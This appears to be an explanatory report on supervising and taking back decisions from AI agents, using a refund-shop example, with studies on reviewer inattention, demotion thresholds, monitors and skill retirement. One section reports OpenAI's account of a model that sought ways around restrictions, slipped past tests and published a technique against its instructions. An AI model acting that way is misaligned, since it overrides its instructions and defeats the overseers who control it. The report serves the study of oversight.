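Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents can weaken the skills needed to supervise them. Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than people can examine them, so reviewers start to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation, and get less practice in forming their own judgement.

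They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, careless approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which then make careful review less likely. Their position paper draws on research about automation in several fields, but it doesn't test whether this loop occurs.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a plan is still unfolding. This difference is a reason to expect adaptation to be harder, though people may still adapt.

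### A tipping point in delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, use a mathematical model to study how skill and delegation affect each other. A person faces many similar tasks, does some herself and delegates the rest. Her skill θ runs from 0 to 1, p is the share she delegates, and θₐ is the AI's fixed skill. After some simplification, the two equations are

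dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, tasks she does herself raise her skill towards 1, and delegated tasks lower it towards 0. The constant Δ sets the strength of this decay. In the second, she delegates more when the AI's results are better than her own and less when they are worse, and κ sets how quickly she responds. The main version assumes that she judges the AI's quality correctly and learns nothing from its work.

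If she always delegates the same share p of her tasks, her skill settles at (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Δp), wherever it started. With Δ = 2, someone who delegates half of her tasks ends up with a skill of one third.

When delegation responds to results, the model has two stable outcomes. The person either reaches full skill and delegates nothing, or loses all skill and delegates everything. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome, so a small initial difference can determine where she ends up.

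Suppose Δ = 2 and both she and the AI start with a skill of 0.5. The boundary is then at one third. If she starts by delegating 30% of her tasks, she ends with full skill, but if she starts at 40%, she ends with none. She is more likely to lose her skill if the AI is better. With an AI skill of 0.8, she loses all of it even if she starts by delegating only 12%.

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that someone who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually gets worse results than if she had never used it, even if delegation helps at first. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a person who practises alone always reaches perfect skill, while the AI stays below it. If the AI were better than any person could become, delegation could permanently improve her results while still eroding her skill.

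Huang and Vishnoi found the same two outcomes when they varied the model's assumptions, for instance by letting the person learn from the AI's work or misjudge its quality. Much of this support comes from simulations, and they have not fitted the model to data on real people. The model also assumes that people either do a task or delegate it, so applying it to someone who approves refunds requires a further assumption about how much approving maintains her skill.

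Even so, as a precaution, the shop could set a fixed share of requests for staff to decide themselves instead of letting that share shrink after every good month. In the model, the tipping point appears only when delegation responds to recent results. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend regular work without AI assistance. The 20 daily audits could serve this purpose if the employee records her own decision before she sees the routine's. It is unknown whether 20 cases out of 1,000 are enough practice, and in the model such a small share would preserve almost no skill.

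### Fewer and larger decisions

Since people reject many plans and few prompts, the shop could ask the manager to approve a change to the refund rules instead of hundreds of refunds. Mitchell and colleagues propose a related method, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and submits it for review as a batch. The figures from Claude Code are only indirect evidence for either approach, because they don't show whether people catch a larger share of the errors in plans than in prompts.

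A plan also leaves out what the agent will do at each step. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent's later actions would match its plan. In Claude Code, a user can approve a plan and switch to auto mode in the same step, so the plan may be the last thing they review. If the manager approves a refund rule, someone still has to check that the payments follow it.

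The shop can also choose cases for review that are more likely to contain errors. In the shadow run, the routine had made a mistake in about three of every eight or nine disagreements, compared with one in 38 refunds chosen at random. An employee who regularly finds errors has more reason to keep looking, though none of the studies here tests whether this raises her sensitivity.

Automated checks can further reduce the number of decisions left to reviewers. The evidence for them is more direct than for any other remedy here, although most of it comes from the company that sells the classifier. The shop's coded checks could reject duplicate refunds and amounts above the order total, leaving the employee with cases that need judgement. Anthropic lets users keep approval prompts for selected actions in auto mode, and the shop could similarly require approval only for account closures and large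 payments.

### Seeded test cases

A seeded check puts known errors among the cases a person reviews and counts how many she catches. The tester study was a seeded check, which is evidence that the method can reveal inattention on a large scale. The study did not test whether seeding makes people more attentive.

The shop could copy 40 past refunds that turned out to be wrong, change the customers' details and mix them into a month of reviews. The payment system must block these test refunds even if the employee approves them. If she catches 12 of the 40, she catches an estimated 30% of wrong refunds. If she also corrects 2% of real refunds, the true error rate is about 2% ÷ 0.30, or 6.7%.

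Forty cases give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for her sensitivity runs from about 18% to 45%, which implies a true error rate between 4.4% and 11%. That range doesn't include the uncertainty in the 2%. The estimate will also be off if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Planting the shop's own past errors helps, but it leaves out the kinds that nobody has caught.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a test case could then take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to judge performance. The shop should tell staff that it plants errors and agree in advance what it will do with the results.

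### Review times and rejection rates

Review times and rejection rates are easier to collect, but neither measures how many errors a person misses. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or that take no longer when the cases become more complex. Review time has to cover only active reading, because elapsed time also includes waiting. In the GitHub study by Yu, Jia and colleagues, the median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the number of comments fell. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to requests waiting longer in a queue.

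A falling rejection rate may mean that the reviewer has stopped checking or that the agent has improved. The shop can tell which by planting errors among the cases she reviews. If she still catches most of them while rejections fall, the agent has probably improved. Setting a target for rejections would be a mistake, because staff could meet it by refusing valid refunds.

The wording of a reviewer's comments is an even weaker sign that approval has become a habit. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined 10,104 comments from the same GitHub data. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how much information the words carried, how often comments mentioned specific code, and whether comments asked for a change. None of these measures declined steadily as reviewers gained experience.

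A program that compared the comments' meanings found that each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance. However, reviewers changed in different directions, and a change of project could have the same effect. The program's F1 score for identifying comments from the later half was 0.74, barely above the 0.71 it would have got by labelling every comment "late". Approval rates also tended to change before wording did, so a manager who waited for the comments to deteriorate would probably notice too late.

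### Breaks and rotation

Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals, but have tested neither. Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks. If fatigue caused the decline in the tester study, stopping well before 50 prompts should help. But testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session still approved it about 83% of the time, so breaks alone would not prevent most of these approvals.

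## When and how to take decisions back

A shop can take decisions back by narrowing what the routine covers, having a person approve drafts again, suspending the routine, repairing it or retiring it. Which of these works depends on what went wrong. For example, if planted errors show that an employee no longer reads the refunds she approves, sending her more refunds to approve will not help.

### Matching the response to the cause

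| What happened | A typical sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The routine got worse | Errors rise after someone updates a skill, a guard or a model | Go back to the previous version, or have a person approve drafts if the errors follow no pattern |
| The world changed | The morning test refund pays the wrong amount | Suspend the routine and repair it |
| The goal changed | The manager changes what refunds are for | Narrow the coverage, and send the affected cases to a person until someone rewrites the routine |
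| The reviewers stopped checking | Staff approve planted errors | Stop promoting routines, and recheck the recent approvals |
| Nobody needs the routine | The model does as well without it, or few requests arrive | Retire it and keep a copy |

The correction rate alone does not show why corrections are rising. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja distinguish three possible causes. If the agent got worse, they roll it back and review it more often. If the experts it learned from changed their method, the agent observes them again and collects new examples. If the standard for judging its work changed, they revise the standard and recalculate the old scores, because otherwise stricter reviewing would make the agent seem to have got worse.

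The shop can tell these apart by rerunning the routine on 100 old refund requests whose right answers staff have confirmed. If the routine now gets some of them wrong, the routine or one of its tools has changed. If it still gets them right but fails on this week's requests, the requests have changed. If staff would now decide the old requests differently, the goal has changed. A fixed script cannot deteriorate by itself, so if it starts making more errors, the cause is always outside it.

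Some faults don't call for a demotion, which is a narrowing of what an agent may do without approval. In Bara's invented example, a team samples 15% of an agent's software tests and misses a faulty one, which turns up later when the team combines its work. The team raises the sample to 25% but leaves the agent's autonomy unchanged because a later step caught the error. A refund has no such later step after the money is sent.

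Inattentive reviewers need a different response, because a return to approval puts the decisions back in front of the same people. In Weber and Taneja's design for routines, the system records how long each reviewer takes, how often she rejects something and how often she opens the evidence. The system suspends the automatic part of admitting new routines for a kind of work if approvals take seconds, nobody opens the evidence and a quarter passes without a rejection. Routines already approved would keep running, so the shop should also recheck everything it promoted during that quarter.

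### Withdrawing coverage

In this design, the system or a person takes a decision back by narrowing or revoking the guard's conditions, which returns the requests to an older version, usually the reasoning agent. Nobody has to authorise the change, because it reduces the agent's autonomy. Weber and Taneja list four triggers: a guard fires, a shadow run's results keep differing from the routine's, a drift detector raises an alarm, or a person revokes their approval.

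Narrowing a routine's coverage costs much less than withdrawing the whole routine. Suppose the refund script wrongly pays refunds that third-party sellers owe, and 40 of its 800 daily requests are for those sellers' goods. Adding a fourth condition, that the shop itself sold the goods, would send those 40 to the reasoning agent at an extra cost of 3.60 dollars a day. Withdrawing the whole routine would cost an extra 72 dollars a day. But the shop can narrow the coverage only once it knows which cases fail, so it is sensible to withdraw the whole routine first, for an afternoon, while someone finds out.

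Claude Code's auto mode uses a simpler trigger. According to Anthropic, it goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. The limit of three stops an agent that keeps retrying something forbidden, while the limit of twenty stops one that mixes forbidden attempts with permitted ones.

False alarms should rarely set off either limit. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If such mistakes were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million attempts, and a session would need about 5,000 ordinary actions to collect twenty. (They are not fully independent, because an agent that retries a harmless action may meet the same mistake again.)

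The refund shop could copy this rule and stop all payments if its coded checks reject three refunds in a row. But the rule would count only rejected refunds, so 30-cent refunds that pass the checks would never trigger it. It also relies on a person to respond to a prompt, and most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command at such a prompt. Three blocks in a row may make a user more cautious, but the study did not test this.

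### Choosing a demotion threshold

*The Digital Apprentice* proposes demoting a skill automatically when the correction rate over a window of outputs exceeds a limit, or when new requests differ too much from familiar ones. Weber and Taneja use a rate rather than a single error so that ordinary variation doesn't switch the agent back and forth. They let whoever runs the system set the limit.

Suppose the shop demotes a routine if staff correct six or more refunds in a window of 50. For a routine with error rate p, and reviewers who catch every error, the chance of demotion in one window is

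1 − Σ C(50, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to 5

With p = 4%, this gives about a 1.4% chance of demoting a routine that is no worse than the promotion limit used earlier. With p = 15%, the chance of demotion is about 78%.

| Demote at | Wrongly demotes a routine with 4% errors | Catches a routine with 15% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more corrections in 50 | 32% | 99% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 95% |
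| 6 or more | 1.4% | 78% |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 48% |

In the top row, the shop uses one limit for both promotion and demotion, so it promotes a routine with two corrections in 50 and demotes it with three. At 20 random audits a day, a window of 50 audits takes two and a half days, so a steady routine with a 4% error rate would lose its autonomy about every eight days and probably regain it soon afterwards. The manager must authorise each return, and a manager who restores the same routine every week will soon do it without checking. If the demotion limit is six, the shop wrongly demotes the routine only about every six months.

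How often a routine is wrongly demoted depends on the number of windows as well as the limit. If staff checked all 800 refunds, they would complete 16 windows a day, and the limit of six would wrongly demote the same routine about every four days.

Bara demotes an agent when its error rate stays above the threshold for two cycles in a row. If the shop treats each window of 50 audits as a cycle and sets the limit at four or more corrections, it wrongly demotes a routine with a 4% error rate in 1.9% of pairs of windows and catches one with a 15% error rate in 91%. This catches more bad routines than a single window with a limit of six, but it needs 100 audits instead of 50. The second window takes another two and a half days, and a routine with a 15% error rate makes 120 wrong refunds a day, or 300 more in that time.

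All these figures get worse if reviewers miss errors. If they catch only half, a 15% error rate looks like 7.5%, and the chance of reaching the limit of six errors falls from 78% to 17%.

A correction rate over 50 cases also detects only a severe rise in errors. A routine with 2.6% errors costs the shop 832 dollars a day at 40 dollars an error, yet it reaches six corrections in about one 50-case window in 500. If the routine is a fixed script, one confirmed error is enough reason to look for the condition that caused it and remove those cases from the coverage, because the script will repeat the error whenever the condition returns. For any kind of agent, one serious error is enough reason to take decisions back. Bara demotes immediately after a critical error, which in the refund shop would include paying a customer without noticing that she had reported an injury.

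### Slow to promote, quick to demote

Bara deliberately makes demotion easy. Any team member can trigger it without formal approval, while promotion takes several cycles of evidence. He argues that organisations under pressure to produce more keep widening delegation, so the rules should counteract this. He also wants demotion to carry no stigma, since people who expect to be blamed for a demotion will put it off.

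The shop's made-up prices support this asymmetry. Each day of delay in demoting a routine with 15% errors costs 4,800 dollars. Demoting a good routine by mistake costs 400 dollars a day in approvals. Twelve days of needless approvals therefore cost as much as one day of delay.

After a false alarm, the rule for restoring a routine determines how long the extra review lasts. If the shop restores the routine after 200 refunds with few corrections, the reviews take a few hours and cost about 100 dollars. Under Bara's minimum of five cycles of full review, with two-week cycles, the same false alarm costs 28,000 dollars before the routine can return even to sampled review. That cost gives managers a strong reason not to demote any routine. A high-volume routine should regain its autonomy after a set number of correct cases rather than a set number of weeks.

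Bara also demotes an agent as soon as the team lacks the capacity to review its work. But his lower tiers require more review of each output, so demotion eases the shortage only if the team also gives the agent less work.

### Keeping the fallback path usable

When the shop takes decisions back from the script, the requests go to a fallback, which can also fail. Here the fallback is the reasoning agent, which still decides 200 refunds a day, so the shop would notice if it stopped working altogether. But the agent may have the same fault as the script. If the payment company starts reading amounts in cents, both still send 30 to the same system, which the company now reads as 30 cents, so switching to the agent doesn't help. The shop then has to hold all payments until someone fixes the request.

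The model behind the agent can also become unavailable, which is one reason Weber and Taneja test the older version before each promotion. If the shop then moves the agent to a newer model, they treat this as a demotion, because the routine passed its tests by comparison with an agent that no longer exists.

Shadow runs test the agent's reasoning but not whether it can pay refunds, since only the routine's decision takes effect. To test both, the shop could switch off the routine for an hour each month, let the reasoning agent decide and pay the 33 or so refunds that arrive, and then switch back. At 9 cents extra per refund, each drill costs about 3 dollars extra.

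People are harder to keep in reserve. If staff go back to approving all 800 refunds, at a minute each, the shop needs more than 13 hours of their time a day. If they have only four hours to spare, they can approve 240, and the backlog grows by 560 a day. The manager should decide in advance which refunds would go to people first, such as those above 30 dollars, and which the reasoning agent would decide alone.

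### When the staff are still there

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, but it reversed the decision about a month after announcing it. The bot sorts incoming calls (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*.

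Staff, however, said that call volumes were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. No independent source has confirmed either side's figures for call volumes, but any manager could check for overtime and team leaders taking calls before deciding that a fallback path is no longer necessary.

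On 21 August, the bank backed down. A spokesperson told Information Age that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The bank apologised and let the 45 employees choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another job in the bank and leaving with a payment. It could offer them their own jobs because the employees had not yet left.

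The bank restored the staff but continued to automate. By May 2026, its messaging service resolved about 84.6% of self-service enquiries from start to finish and could pass sensitive conversations to a person, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. Hundreds of outsourced chat workers have since reportedly lost their jobs (Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*, citing Bloomberg), and the bank's chief executive still expects smaller teams for some work (The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*). The 2025 reversal is therefore evidence that the bank misjudged how many people it needed then, but much weaker evidence that machines could not take over the work later.

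Reversal takes longer when a company has to bring in knowledge from outside. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* reports that Ford hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers over three years after AI tools for quality control fell short. Some were former employees, though Ford has not said that it dismissed them because of AI. A Ford vice president admitted that the company had paid too little attention to the knowledge of its most expert engineers. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took back only part of the work from AI. It resumed hiring customer service staff in 2025 but kept AI for routine enquiries.

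The refund shop can protect itself with little effort by having staff handle some returns without AI, so that they stay in practice. Bara schedules regular cycles of this kind for delegated tasks. At the shop, they would also show the manager how long the work takes now.

### A pause and a staged return at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a fuller sequence of pausing, repairing and restoring. The company had given a limited group of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. The company's existing tests had not detected this behaviour. Checking single actions was a poor defence, because each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have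 approved.

OpenAI paused internal use and built new tests from the incidents. It found that the model retained instructions less well as a run got longer, and trained the model to retain them. It also added a monitor that examines the whole run. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored access for limited internal use. The safeguards were deliberately cautious at first, and OpenAI has since adjusted them to interrupt less often.

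By 20 July 2026, several weeks after the return began, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for the replay. OpenAI also acknowledges that a replayed model may not attempt the same thing again, so some of the improvement could be chance.

The refund shop can use the method with fewer doubts, because a script handles the same case the same way every time. Each wrong refund becomes a permanent test that a repaired routine must pass. The shop should also test the routine on recent cases that weren't used in the repair, since a script just fixed for ten known refunds will get those ten right.

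The pause did not undo one of the model's earlier actions. During a test, the model had published a technique on a public website against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but this could not retract the technique because other people had already read it. Six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cite it. The technique was useful and apparently did no harm.

### Finding and repairing earlier refunds

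Suppose a customer calls the shop to report that she was refunded 30 cents instead of $30. The reasoning agent uses the same payment system, so an employee suspends all refunds and holds new requests.

Next, she has to find the other customers who were underpaid. She can't rely on complaints, because many customers will not have checked their accounts. She compares each payment record with the amount the shop approved, working backwards until the two agree, and finds that the underpayments began on Tuesday at two o'clock. In the 48 hours that followed, the routine paid 1,600 refunds. If each should have been 30 dollars but was only 30 cents, the shop owes 1,600 × 29.70 = 47,520 dollars. She runs the same comparison on the refunds that the reasoning agent paid.

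Paying the difference could overpay some customers, since a colleague may already have refunded some of those who complained. The repair script looks up the total already paid on each order and pays only what is missing. The employee runs it on one order, checks how much arrives, and then releases the rest. Each correction includes the original refund's number so that a second run cannot pay it again.

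The agent may also have saved some of the wrong refunds as worked examples, with the wrong format for the payment request, and the routine's record counts all 1,600 as correct. The shop should delete those examples and restart the record from the repair. The corrected script, which now has a read-back that includes the currency unit, first drafts refunds for approval. Once enough drafts have been approved, the manager authorises it to issue refunds without approval again.

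The shop may choose not to reverse errors in the customer's favour. If the routine paid 40 customers who had already received replacement kettles, the shop may accept the loss of 1,200 dollars rather than demand money from people who did nothing wrong. Wrong refusals are more urgent because the refused customers may have given up, so the shop has to contact them itself.

When no record shows which decisions were wrong, the shop can run the repaired routine over the old requests and have staff read only the cases where its answer differs from the original. A month of routine refunds is 24,000 requests, which cost 240 dollars to run at 1 cent each. If the old version erred on 2.6% of them and the new one is right, staff have 624 differences to read, which takes about ten hours. Using the reasoning agent instead would cost 2,400 dollars, and because its answers change between runs about 5% of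 the time, it would raise the number of differences to nearly 1,800.

This depends on a log that goes back far enough. In the 45 coding sessions that Khan and Kumar K S examined, 48.1% of the recorded data lay beyond the two-megabyte limit at which some monitoring tools stop replaying a session. When one session reused a file from another, the median gap was 8.8 days, so the effects of a mistake can appear long after a short log has dropped the record of it. The log must also show whether each action succeeded, because 40 of the 3,548 file changes requested in those sessions never took effect. A shop that corrected refunds using only a list of requests could end up "correcting" payments it had never made.

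Keeping everything is also risky, because 16 of the 45 sessions contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys. Khan and Kumar K S therefore built a log that stores no content and takes up a fifth of the space. It can show that nobody altered the record, but it can't be used to rerun old refund decisions, because that requires the order date, price and packaging values the guard received. For each refund, the shop should keep those values, the version of the routine, the amount approved and the payment system's confirmation, and leave out the rest of the conversation.

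### Retiring skills that nobody needs

A routine can also become unnecessary without anything going wrong, for example when a newer model can already do what a skill was written to teach it. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows why checking whether the agent gets the same results without the skill is not a sound way to decide whether to retire it. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1.

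| Skill for | Score with the skill | Score without it | Gain | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the order before paying | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Retire it |
| Splitting a refund between two cards | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Repair it |
| The shop's own rules on gift sets | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Keep it |

The first two skills both have a gain of zero, but the model has mastered one task and cannot do the other at all. More runs would not tell them apart, because the true gain is zero in both cases. Wang and colleagues therefore test the model without the skill and retire the skill only if the model scores at least 0.8. They score only the items that require something the skill teaches.

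A high score can also mean that the task was too easy to need the skill. To rule this out, the researchers trust the score only if the skill helps at least one other model on the same task. Nearly half of the scores of 0.8 or more failed this check.

They compared their rule with a published one that retires a skill when its gain is within 0.10 of zero. Across four models, the published rule removed 58% to 65% of the skills for tasks that the model failed both with and without the skill. Their rule removed none, but this is true by definition, because the same score decides which skills fall in this group and which ones the rule removes. In a fairer check, they applied each rule on one task and judged the skill on another. The published rule then removed 45% of such skills and theirs removed 14%, based on only 29 decisions.

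The practical benefit of the proposed rule is less certain. On the SkillsBench tasks, removing the 18 skills it selected made no detectable difference to the agent's results, and neither did removing the 31 that the published rule selected. Removing every skill lowered the results by 19.1 percentage points. The argument for the proposed rule rests on which skills it keeps for future users, because the tests detected no loss from using the published rule.

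A decision to retire a skill may not carry over to another model. For 37% of the skills, tests on at least two of the four models led to opposite verdicts. If the shop moves its reasoning agent to another model, it should retest retired skills before leaving them retired. It should also test each skill on several different requests rather than repeat one, because testing on three tasks with one run each misclassified 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% for one task run three times.

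This test suits skills that teach a model something. Using it on the refund script would lead the shop to retire the script wrongly, because the reasoning agent could always handle standard refunds and the shop wrote the script to make them cheaper and more consistent. A script becomes unnecessary when too few requests arrive for its savings to cover its upkeep, or when reasoning gets so cheap that the script saves nothing.

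Wang and colleagues make retirement reversible by withdrawing the skill from one model while leaving it in the library. Weber and Taneja delete unused versions but record each deletion so that the gap stays visible. The refund shop has a further reason to keep the old script, because if a customer disputes a refund decision from last spring, staff can run the version that made it and see which condition she failed.
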